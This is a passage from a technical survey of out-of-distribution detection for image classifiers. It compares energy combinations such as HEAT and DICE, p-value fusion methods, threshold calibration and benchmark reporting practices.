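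*CORE* (2026) argues that terms computed from the same full feature vector tend to degrade together when that representation has problems. Its examples are NNGuide, which multiplies the logit energy by a nearest-neighbour similarity, and ComboOOD, which adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis distance. To reduce the overlap, *CORE* splits the feature vector into a part aligned with the classifier and a part perpendicular to it, then scores each separately. The paper describes the two scores' failures as approximately independent by construction. This seems too strong, because perpendicular parts of a vector can still be statistically dependent, and blurring a photograph, for example, could change both.

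NNGuide's product also differs from a product of densities. Multiplying two densities adds their energies. Multiplying the energies themselves does not correspond to multiplying densities, and it can fail when standardisation makes some energies negative. For example, energies of −2 and −2 have the same product as 2 and 2, although the first pair belongs to a very typical input and the second to an unusual one.

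Combining terms doesn't always help either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested ViM and a simple sum of normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum improved detection of Textures for some models, but neither method consistently beat the Mahalanobis score or softmax confidence alone. These results conflict with the more uniform gains Wang and colleagues reported, and suggest that users should measure how strongly a new energy correlates with the existing ones on held-out ID data before adding it. A correlation close to 1 is a good reason to leave the new term out, though a low correlation doesn't guarantee that the terms make different mistakes on OOD inputs.

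### Replacing the logit energy with DICE

Improving one of the terms can help more than adding another. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) changes only the logits used for OOD detection. For each feature coordinate and class, it multiplies the coordinate's weight by its value and averages the product over ID data. It keeps the weights with the largest average contributions, sets the rest to zero and computes the logit energy from the remaining weights. The original last layer still makes the predictions, so classification accuracy doesn't change.

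For example, suppose a class has weights of 1, 0.5 and 3 on three coordinates that average 4, 1 and 0.1 on ID images. The average ID logit is then 4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 4.8. An OOD image with coordinates of 0.5, 1 and 4 gets a logit of 13, mostly from the third coordinate, which is small on ID images. If DICE keeps only the first weight, the average ID logit becomes 4 and the OOD logit 0.5, so the OOD image no longer appears more in-distribution than the average ID image.

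Lafon and colleagues replaced HEAT's logit energy with a corrected version of DICE. The next table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 backbone with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The last row comes from Sun and Li, who combined DICE with ReAct's truncation of large activations.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | 53.7 | 58.8 | 66.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
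| DICE | 26.6 | 36.5 | 47.9 | 32.6 | 35.9 |
| HEAT with logit energy | 28.1 | 44.6 | 58.8 | 5.9 | 34.4 |
| HEAT with DICE | 24.4 | 39.5 | 53.2 | 9.7 | 31.7 |
| DICE with ReAct | 18.6 | 25.5 | 36.9 | 28.1 | 27.3 |

Replacing the logit energy with DICE reduces HEAT's average FPR95 from 34.4% to 31.7%. Detection improves on every dataset except Textures, where it gets worse. This is surprising because DICE alone detects textures much better than the logit energy alone. A better term can therefore make the combined score worse on some inputs, presumably because its remaining mistakes overlap more with those of the other terms.

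DICE alone also beats HEAT with DICE on both scene datasets, SUN and Places. The Gaussian energies are weak there, and weighting them equally with DICE makes the combined score worse. Their gain on Textures outweighs these losses. DICE with ReAct has a lower average than either version of HEAT and needs no learned correction, though it accepts about three times as many textures as HEAT with DICE. The two papers' evaluations seem close enough to compare, since their averages for the logit energy differ by less than a point.

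DICE doesn't improve on the ordinary logit energy on every network. Sun and Li used it to reduce the logit energy's average FPR95 from 68.5% to 49.7% on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. On Lafon and colleagues' ResNet-34, DICE was slightly worse than the ordinary logit energy, whether the ID data was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

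## Combining detectors by rank or p-value

HEAT puts its energies on one scale by matching their means and standard deviations (section 6). This works well if the energies have similarly shaped distributions on ID data. Other scores, such as softmax confidence or cosine similarity, can have distributions with very different shapes. An alternative is to replace each score with its rank among the scores of held-out ID inputs, then combine the ranks using methods that statisticians developed for pooling the results of separate studies.

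### What the mean and standard deviation leave out

Suppose two scores both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID data, but one follows a normal distribution and the other is an exponential variable minus one, which has a long upper tail. On the normal score, 0.13% of ID inputs exceed 3, compared with 1.8% on the skewed score. Standardisation treats a 3 on either score as equally strong evidence, although ID inputs exceed it about fourteen times as often on the skewed score.

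This matters most when the combined score is the maximum of the two scores. If they are independent, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 2.26. The skewed score exceeds this threshold on 3.8% of ID inputs and the normal score on 1.2%, so the skewed score causes about three quarters of the false alarms.

A p-value removes the difference in shape. Let r be the number of held-out ID inputs, and let high scores mean "unusual". A test input with score s gets

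p = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at least s) / (r + 1).

If one of 99 held-out inputs scores at least as high as the test input, p is 2/100 = 0.02. For new ID inputs, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the score. Any increasing transformation of a score leaves p unchanged, so p-values from distances, probabilities and energies are directly comparable. Converting a single score to p-values preserves the ranking of inputs, apart from ties, so it hardly affects that score's AUROC.

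The reference inputs should not come from the classifier's training data, for the same reason as with HEAT's means and standard deviations (section 6). *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) allows a sample from either the training or the validation set. But the paper's ResNet-50 classifies 87.5% of ImageNet training images correctly and only 76.1% of validation images, so the two samples are not interchangeable.

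### Fisher, Tippett and Stouffer

Suppose three detectors give an input p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.50. Fisher's method adds their logarithms:

T = −2 ∑ log p_k = −2 log(0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 13.8.

If the K detectors are independent, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom on ID data. With six degrees of freedom, the probability of a value at least this large is exp(−T/2) · (1 + T/2 + T²/8) ≈ 0.032.

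Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value. Any of three detectors could produce a small value by chance, so the method corrects a smallest p-value of 0.01 to 1 − (1 − 0.01)³ ≈ 0.030.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value to the point on a standard normal curve with that probability above it. The points here are 2.33, 0.84 and 0. Their sum divided by √3 is 1.83, and the probability above 1.83 is about 0.034.

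The three methods agree closely on this input, but they can disagree strongly on others.

| p-values | Fisher | Tippett | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.271 | 0.013 |
| 0.001, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.380 |

Stouffer's method is most sensitive to weak evidence from every detector, while Tippett's is most sensitive to strong evidence from one. Fisher's method gives a small value in all three rows, so it is a reasonable default when the kind of OOD input is unknown.

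These methods closely resemble HEAT's composition. If every score is exactly normal on ID data, Stouffer's method ranks inputs in the same order as the mean of the standardised energies (β = 0). Tippett's method corresponds to taking the maximum, except that each detector causes the same share of false alarms.

### Correlated detectors

The formulas above assume independent detectors, but two scores computed from the same image are rarely independent. In the extreme case, three detectors always give identical p-values, so they provide no more evidence than one. If all three give 0.05, the correct combined value is 0.05, but Fisher's formula gives 0.006. At a threshold of 0.05, which should flag 5% of ID inputs, Fisher's method would flag 12%, Stouffer's 17%, and Tippett's only 1.7%.

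Brown's correction, which Dadalto and colleagues use with Fisher's method, estimates the mean M and variance V of T on ID data. It then treats T as c times a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom, where

c = V / (2M) and k′ = 2M² / V.

Three independent detectors have M = 6 and V = 12, so c = 1 and k′ = 6, which gives the original formula. Three identical detectors have V = 36, so c = 3 and k′ = 2, and the corrected value for the input above is exactly 0.05. For moderately correlated detectors with V = 18, the value in the first row of the table rises from 0.032 to 0.056, so a detector with a 5% cut-off would then accept the input.

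Hartung's correction does the same for Stouffer's method. It replaces √K in the denominator with √(K + K(K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the normal values. With ρ = 0.25, the value in the first row rises from 0.034 to 0.068.

With equal weights, neither correction changes the order of inputs, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. The corrections matter only if the user wants the combined value to be an actual false-alarm rate. A simpler way to get one is to compute the combined score on ID inputs and rank each new input's score against those. This requires no assumption about how the detectors depend on one another.

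### Extreme inputs

With 1,000 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001. An energy slightly above every reference value gets this p-value, and so does one a hundred standard deviations higher. This matters little for a single detector, because both energies exceed any sensible threshold.

The size of the reference set limits how small a detector's p-value can be, and this limit can be serious when many detectors are combined. Suppose one of 14 independent detectors finds an input more unusual than all 1,000 reference inputs, and the other 13 each give it a p-value of 0.5. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.28, so the combined detector accepts the input. If a larger reference set had shown that the first p-value was really one in a million, the combined p-value would be about 0.02. A mean of standardised energies doesn't have this limit, since one large enough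 energy can always raise it above the threshold.

The formula in *Combine and Conquer* omits the +1 terms, so an input more extreme than every reference value on any one detector gets p = 0 for that detector and an infinite Fisher statistic. Such an input is always flagged, even if it is ID and only slightly more extreme than the reference set. With 14 detectors, there are 14 chances for this to happen.

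### How much ranks improve on standardisation

Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50, including the logit energy, Mahalanobis distance, ViM, DICE and nearest neighbours. They fitted the combination on ID data alone and tested it on eight OOD datasets. The next table gives the average AUROC for different ways of putting the scores on one scale and merging them. Min-max scaling maps the lowest and highest reference scores to 0 and 1.

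| Scale | Mean | Most unusual score | Least unusual score | Stouffer | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 89.1 | 87.9 | 85.6 | – | – |
| Standardised | 89.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Rank | 89.3 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Fisher's method improves on the standardised mean by only half a point. Ranks help more with the rule that takes the most unusual score, raising AUROC from 87.4% to 88.5%. This makes sense because that rule depends on the tails of the distributions, which standardisation doesn't match.

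A test in *CORE* (2026) also suggests that the exact scaling matters little when scores are added. The CORE detector adds two scores, and its average AUROC over five networks was 84.9% with standardised scores, 84.7% with min-max scaling and 82.1% with no scaling. The test did not include ranks.

Combining 14 scores is more useful for avoiding bad results than for achieving the best ones. In Dadalto and colleagues' test, the best single score was MaxCos, which is based on cosine similarity. It averaged 88.4%, but ranged from 98.4% on Textures to 69.6% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset. Fisher's method, which combined all 14 scores, reached 96.4% and 75.8% on the same two datasets. It beat every single score on four of the eight datasets and never ranked below fourth against them, even though one of the 14, a Mahalanobis score, averaged only 69.6%.

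### Choosing which detectors to combine

Dadalto and colleagues used the OOD test data to find the best subset of the 14 scores. A subset of four reached an average of 91.4%, compared with 89.8% for all 14. The best four for SSB-hard reached 79.7% on that dataset, but they differed from the best four for an easier dataset. Dropping the weakest score did not always help. Choosing a good subset could therefore improve detection, but a user without OOD data can't choose one this way.

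Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, made this choice the centre of their study. They started from 28 scores and tested four ways to combine a small set of them:

- **Vote.** Each detector flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold, with the same false-alarm rate for every detector. The input counts as OOD if at least half of the detectors flag it.
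- **Empirical distribution.** The combined score is the share of ID calibration inputs that score no higher than the test input on every detector at once.
- **Copula.** This estimates the same share with a formula. A standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, describes each score, and a function called a copula describes how the scores depend on one another.
- **Optimal-transport quantiles.** The method places points on nested spheres and matches them to the calibration inputs' score vectors at the lowest total squared distance. The radii of the points matched to an input give its quantile. A boundary drawn around the inputs with low quantiles then separates ID from OOD.

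The empirical distribution and the copula both give high combined scores to inputs on which all the individual scores are high. For independent scores, the share is the product of the terms 1 − p_k. It is 0.73 for three p-values of 0.10 but 0.01 for p-values of 0.001, 0.90 and 0.90, which Tippett's method ranks as the most unusual input in the earlier table. These two methods can therefore miss an input that only one detector flags. Unlike the empirical distribution, the copula is a fitted distribution, so it can still rank inputs beyond the highest calibration score.

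The 28 scores form 378 pairs and far too many larger sets to test, so Novello and colleagues also used two search methods. Beam search adds one score at a time and keeps the most promising sets. Sensitivity analysis tests 1,000 random sets of up to four scores and uses logistic regression to estimate which scores appear most often in the best sets. The table shows AUROC for sets chosen by the sensitivity analysis.

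| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 90.7 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 93.0 |
| Vote | 91.1 | 95.6 | 81.9 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Empirical distribution | 90.2 | 96.1 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 95.1 |
| Copula | 90.7 | 96.7 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| Optimal transport | 90.9 | 96.5 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 94.5 |

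The four methods differ by at most 1.2 points in any column, so even a simple vote performs almost as well as optimal transport. The choice of scores matters more. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, the copula reached 88.2% with the scores chosen by sensitivity analysis but 85.1% with those chosen by beam search. Sets of more than four scores gave little or no improvement.

However, these gains depend on OOD data. Novello and colleagues chose the sets on one half of each OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, so the detectors are not post-hoc in the sense of section 1. They also tried choosing sets with outlier datasets that do not overlap with the test data. Many of the sets chosen this way still offered a better trade-off between near- and far-OOD detection than any single score. This method is more realistic, but it still requires outliers. Each search also returned between 9 and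 18 sets, without a rule for picking one.

### Detectors from different encoders

Scores from different networks may fail on different inputs. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines diffusion densities on the features of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. Each encoder has two diffusion models, one for raw features and one for standardised features. The steps are:

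1. Convert each model's log density to a p-value by its rank on held-out ID data.
2. Take the smaller of the two p-values for each encoder.
3. Convert this minimum to a new p-value by ranking it against the same minimum on ID data. For two independent detectors, the minimum averages one third instead of one half on ID inputs, so without this step it would look too small.
4. Take the smallest of the three results and compare it with a threshold set on ID data.

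The next table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The last column uses copies of CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions, which a user may not want to count as OOD. The first three rows show the better diffusion model for each encoder.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
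| All three combined | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |
| Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 |

The combination never beats the best encoder for a dataset, but it stays within three points of it and doesn't require identifying that encoder in advance. Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 alone do better than the combination on SVHN and CIFAR-100, so the main evidence for fusion here comes from the corrupted images.

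The paper proves that, at any fixed threshold, the minimum flags at least as many OOD inputs as the best single encoder. This is less helpful than it sounds, because the minimum also flags more ID inputs. With three independent encoders, a threshold of 0.05 flags 14% of ID inputs, and the threshold must be lowered to 0.017 to flag only 5%. On SVHN, when thresholds are set to accept 95% of ID inputs, CLIP alone accepts 13.9% of the OOD images, while the combination accepts 30.9%.

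Including an encoder that can't detect a given shift therefore makes the combination worse at detecting that shift. Removing the ResNet-50 raised AUROC on SVHN from 95.1% to 96.3%, although it lowered AUROC on the corrupted images by 13 points. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, CLIP alone reached 90.3% on SVHN but the combination reached only 80.6%, because the ResNet-50 was close to random and DINOv2 reached 64.2%.

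To choose encoders without OOD datasets, *Tippett-minimum Fusion* measures how far each model's log density falls when ID images are blurred and made noisy. This ranked the six models in the same order as their AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10. Another measure, the share of variation in log density that class membership explains, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with AUROC on CIFAR-100. Both results look useful, but they come from only three encoders, with two similar models each. The paper also suggests adding an encoder only if its scores have a rank correlation below 0.5 with those of the encoders already chosen. The correlations between the three encoders' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.39.

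### Detectors from one feature vector

Most users have only one backbone. *CORE* objects to combining scores from the same full feature vector (section 6) because they fail together. Its own two scores are the logit energy and a cosine similarity. To compute the similarity, it removes the part of the feature vector that points along the predicted class's weight vector, then compares the direction of the remainder with the average direction for that class.

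The table shows the correlation between these two scores on ID data and the AUROC of their standardised sum.

| Network and ID data | Correlation | Better single score | Sum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.32 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.07 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 |
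| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.06 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 |

The sum beats both scores on every network, which supports the choice of scores. The results give less support to the explanation, because the network with the highest correlation gained the most. Across these five networks, low correlation on ID data seems to be a poor predictor of how much a combination will gain.

ComboOOD, one of *CORE*'s examples of a fragile combination, dropped to 71.2% on the ViT, well below *CORE*'s 84.3%. But the ImageNet comparison used only about 1% of the training images for calibration, and ComboOOD reached 83.7% with all of them. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it scored 87.7%, against 82.1% for *CORE*. *CORE* attributes ComboOOD's low correlation of −0.06 on this network to a Mahalanobis term that is no better than chance and adds only noise. That is hard to reconcile with the scores, since the Mahalanobis distance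 alone reached 66.3%, and combining it with nearest neighbours improved on the 81.5% that nearest neighbours scored alone.

*CORE* also compared ways to merge its two scores. The sum averaged 84.9%, while two rules that give more weight to either the larger or the smaller score averaged 83.8% and 82.7%. Like HEAT's results near β = 0, this favours simple addition when both scores carry some information about most inputs.

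### Weights that change with the input

*TriScore* (2026) gives more weight to the most unusual score (section 6). It standardises its three scores and subtracts a threshold from each, the 90th percentile on ID data for the energy and the 70th for the other two. It sets negative results to zero, divides by 0.6 and applies softmax to get the weights. For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed on ID data and an input's standardised scores are 3.0 for the energy and 0 for the other two. The energy gets a weight of about 0.90, so the combined score is about 2.7, while the plain mean would be 1.0. When all three scores are equal, the weighted mean equals the plain mean.

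All *TriScore* settings come from at most 5,000 ID images or from fixed defaults. On natural OOD images, its average AUROC over four ImageNet networks was 82.7%, below seven of the 15 single detectors in the comparison, including ViM at 85.4%. An equal-weight version did better on these images. On ImageNet images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, *TriScore* had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, between 62.1% and 72.0%. These attacks did not target the detector, and the paper says that it does not withstand attacks that do. For ordinary distribution shift, there is little reason to replace a fixed mean with this more complicated rule.

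### When to use energies and when to use p-values

For a few energies with similar distributions, such as HEAT's two Gaussian mixtures, the standardised mean is the better starting point. It needs only each energy's mean and standard deviation, which a few hundred held-out inputs are enough to estimate well, and it still distinguishes between extreme inputs. The half-point gain from Fisher's method in Dadalto and colleagues' test came from combining 14 very different scores and may be smaller for three energies. If histograms of the energies on ID data show that one has a much longer upper tail than the others, ranks are worth trying.

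P-values are a better choice if the scores include probabilities, similarities or distances, or if the combined score is the maximum. Fisher's method is the natural default. Tippett's method suits a few detectors that each cover a different kind of shift, as the three encoders do. Stouffer's method suits near-OOD inputs that get slightly unusual scores from every detector.

The reference set must be large enough for the chosen combining rule. With 14 independent detectors and a 5% false-alarm rate, Tippett's method flags an input when any p-value falls below about 0.0037. Only three or four of 1,000 reference inputs would have p-values that low for each detector, so the threshold would be very noisy. Using several thousand reference inputs, or fewer detectors, would make it more reliable.

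Users without OOD data should choose the scores before looking at any test results and weight them equally, whichever method they use. A sensible set contains one logit score and one or two feature scores, each known to work on similar backbones.

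## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A score only ranks inputs. To turn it into a detector, the user has to choose a threshold and flag inputs that score above it, and then measure how often the detector is right. Both steps need data that was not used to fit the energies.

### Splitting the data and setting the threshold

The procedure uses three separate sets of ID data:

1. Fit the starting densities and train the corrections on the first set, usually the classifier's training images.
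2. Standardise the energies and set the threshold on a calibration set, which neither the classifier nor the detector has seen.
3. Keep the remaining ID data for the final test, together with the OOD datasets.

To accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector uses the k-th smallest energy among the n calibration inputs as its threshold, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up. With n = 1,000, k is 951. The 1,000 energies divide the number line into 1,001 intervals, and a new ID input's energy is equally likely to fall in any of them. Fifty intervals lie above the threshold, so on average 50/1,001 of ID inputs, just under 5%, cause a false alarm. This holds for any shape of energy distribution, provided that new ID inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs.

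A particular calibration set can still be unlucky. For 95% of calibration sets, the actual false-alarm rate falls within these ranges:

| Calibration inputs | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The OpenOOD benchmark holds out 1,000 validation samples, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses as its trusted ID data. That is enough to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. A 1% target is harder to meet, because the actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Published FPR95 values don't include this uncertainty when the threshold is set on the ID test images themselves.

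Mislabelled calibration images also move the threshold. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 of these, or 1.3% of the validation set, show something outside all the classes. Even a good detector flags only about a third of the 655, so they would account for roughly half a percentage point of a 5% false-alarm rate. The effect is small at 5% but matters more at lower false-alarm rates.

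### Choosing hyperparameters without the test data

Lafon and colleagues compared values of the penalty weight λ and the composition parameter β on OOD test data (sections 4 and 6). They describe no separate OOD validation set, so the test data may have influenced their choice of 10 for λ. Any bias is probably small, because with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, values from 2 to 50 all improved on the uncorrected mixture. The choice of β is less of a concern because they kept 0 even though −1 did better.

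The sampler's initial Langevin step size rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ between the 2022 and 2023 papers, and its initial noise scale rose from 0.001 to 0.005. By the estimate in section 4, the larger noise scale moves a 512-dimensional chain by about 0.3 in total instead of 0.06. Lafon and colleagues don't explain the changes, but they used the same settings for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tunes detector settings on a held-out set of ID and OOD images. This avoids tuning on the test data, but it makes the detectors depend on OOD examples. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tunes on ID validation data alone, which is closer to what a user of a post-hoc detector can do.

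Tuning on the test data can be acceptable when it favours the rival methods in a comparison. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) picks a setting for two rival methods by minimising their FPR95 on the OOD test sets, and presents the results as an upper bound on their performance. Tuning a newly proposed method this way would exaggerate its performance.

A HEAT user without OOD data can choose λ from the spread of the starting energy, as section 4 described, and leave β at 0. Anyone who tunes on OOD examples should take them from datasets that don't appear in the test, and report having done so.

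### What a test should report

A test should report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately and name the datasets in each group, because the groups change. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists OpenOOD's current groups for ImageNet as SSB-hard and NINCO for near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O for far-OOD. When Lafon and colleagues used the benchmark in 2023, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O counted as near-OOD, so their near-OOD average is not comparable with a current one.

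Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace these judgements with distances between datasets, computed from CLIP embeddings, and use them to sort the datasets into near, mid and far groups. SVHN is mid-OOD for CIFAR but far-OOD for TinyImageNet. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a simple near/far split resulted in a statistical tie between eight scores on far-OOD data. When the middle group was separated out, one score led on mid-OOD data and two others led on far-OOD data.

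OOD datasets also need checking for ID objects. The NINCO paper reports such images in existing ImageNet benchmarks. If 5% of the images in an OOD dataset show ID classes, a perfect detector will accept 95% of those images and have an FPR95 of about 4.75%.

Several seeds are necessary because the classifier and the correction vary between training runs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained each main combination of backbone and training method with five seeds, while Lafon and colleagues report one figure per test. The size of the OOD dataset also limits precision. An FPR95 of 64% on the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k has a margin of error of almost four points.

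### How often an alarm is right

When OOD inputs are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's alarms are correct, even though its FPR95 stays the same. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 23.5%, HEAT's average on CIFAR-10. It flags 76.5% of the 100 OOD inputs, or about 76, and 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495, so only about 13% of its alarms are correct.

In general, let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, d the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and a the false-alarm rate on ID inputs. The share of alarms that are right is

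πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 76 of 100 | 495 | 13% |
| 10% | 765 of 1,000 | 450 | 63% |

Catching more OOD inputs at this threshold would barely raise the share of alarms that are right. If the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs in the 1% case, that share would be only 17%, up from 13%. Reducing false alarms helps more. A stricter threshold that flagged 1% of ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs would give 99 false alarms and 50 correct ones, so about a third of the alarms would be right. However, the detector would miss 50 OOD inputs instead of 24. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Having only 13% of alarms be right may be fine if an alarm just sends an image to a second model, but not if it stops a production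 line.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs, but it can be misleading when ID inputs count as the positives. In a test with 50,000 ID images and 5,640 OOD textures, random scoring would get about 90%. Lafon and colleagues' OpenOOD results count ID inputs as the positives, and HEAT's AUPR there rounds to 100.0% on far-OOD data.

### HEAT's results in 2023

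The next table compares the full version of HEAT, which combines three corrected energies, with the other method that had the lowest average FPR95 in each test. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

| ID data and network | HEAT | Best other method by FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 23.5 / 94.8 | ViM, 28.8 / 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 63.9 / 83.0 | SSD+, 66.2 / 81.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.4 / 92.6 | DICE, 35.9 / 90.9 |
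| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training | 25.5 / 94.6 | Nearest neighbours, 39.2 / 90.6 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 16.4 / 96.5 | ViM, 18.1 / 96.2 |
| ImageNet, OpenOOD near-OOD, ResNet-50 | 55.2 / 84.8 | ReAct, 57.2 / 79.3 |
| ImageNet, OpenOOD far-OOD, ResNet-50 | 2.6 / 99.4 | ViM, 6.9 / 98.4 |

HEAT has the best average in every row, but its results on individual datasets are uneven. It had the lowest FPR95 on five of the six datasets with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and on all four with the contrastively trained ResNet-50, where the comparison included only two other scores. It had the lowest FPR95 on none of the four with the ordinary ResNet-50, and on only one of six with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. That one was LSUN, where it beat softmax confidence by 0.1 points. Its highest FPR95 in the CIFAR-100 test was 83.7%, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, where it came sixth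 of eight methods and softmax confidence had 80.0%. HEAT's average is good because it avoids very bad results. For example, softmax confidence accepts 62.0% of SVHN images, while HEAT accepts only 21.7%.

With the ordinary ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, HEAT's lead on ImageNet comes from the Textures dataset. On the three other datasets, DICE averaged 37.0% with the ResNet-50 and HEAT averaged 43.8% (section 6). With the vision transformer, HEAT accepted 6.9% of iNaturalist images, compared with 2.1% for the Mahalanobis score and 2.6% for ViM. Without Textures, ViM's average would be 17.3% and HEAT's 17.6%. These two tests are therefore good evidence that HEAT detects textures, but weaker evidence that it detects unfamiliar objects and scenes better than the other methods.

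The OpenOOD results are similarly mixed. ReAct did better than HEAT on Species, a set of plant and animal photographs, where it accepted 68.4% of the images against HEAT's 74.3%, and on iNaturalist, where it accepted 19.3% against 27.4%. HEAT still had the lowest average over all six OOD datasets, at 37.7%, followed by GradNorm, a gradient-based score, at 45.7%.

The paper contains several inconsistent figures, though none changes the ranking. For ImageNet with the ResNet-50, the main results table gives an average AUROC of 92.0%, while the text and a later table give 92.6%. The scores for the four datasets in that row average 92.65%, so 92.0% is evidently a misprint. HEAT's far-OOD FPR95 on OpenOOD is 2.4% in the text and 2.6% in the table. The text gives HEAT's near-OOD advantage over nearest neighbours as 2.6 points of AUROC, but the table implies 4.0.

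The timing figures are more seriously inconsistent. The table gives 500 ms for the ResNet-50, 8 ms for each of the two Gaussian mixtures, 0.4 ms for the logit energy and 1 ms for each of the three correction networks. These add up to the 519.4 ms listed for HEAT, an overhead of about 4%. But the text gives HEAT's time as 5.194 ms and attributes 84% of it to the ResNet-50, whereas the table implies 96%. The times in the table probably refer to a batch, since a ResNet-50 doesn't need half a second for one image on the GPU used. The two mixtures account for most of the overhead in the table, and the learned corrections add only 3 ms. These figures exclude training time.

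### Later benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of HEAT. The later studies below don't include it, but they do test the kinds of score it combines, and on a much wider range of networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four ID datasets. On VGG-13, the logit energy and the largest logit were most often among the best scores for near-OOD data. As the shift grew, scores that compare a feature vector with class means or decision boundaries replaced them as the leading scores. This supports HEAT's reason for combining logit and feature energies. The pattern didn't hold on the transformer, where the leading scores included several that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data, as ViM's residual does.

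They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network without any OOD data, using how tightly each class's training features cluster around their mean and how well the class means align with the classifier's weights. A predictor trained on VGG-13 networks picked a shortlist of scores for each ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest fixed choice did. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size, so the method isn't yet a general way to choose starting energies.

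Training can change the ranking even when the architecture stays the same. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. Average AUROC tended to rise with classification accuracy up to the original network's 76.2%. Above that, it tended to fall, but only very weakly (rank correlation −0.08). AUROC fell more for scores based on logits or particular activations than for scores based on feature geometry. Krumpl and colleagues link this to strong regularisation such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images and narrow the range of the largest logits. HEAT gives its logit energy the same weight as each mixture, so it may do worse on a modern ResNet-50 than its 2023 results suggest.

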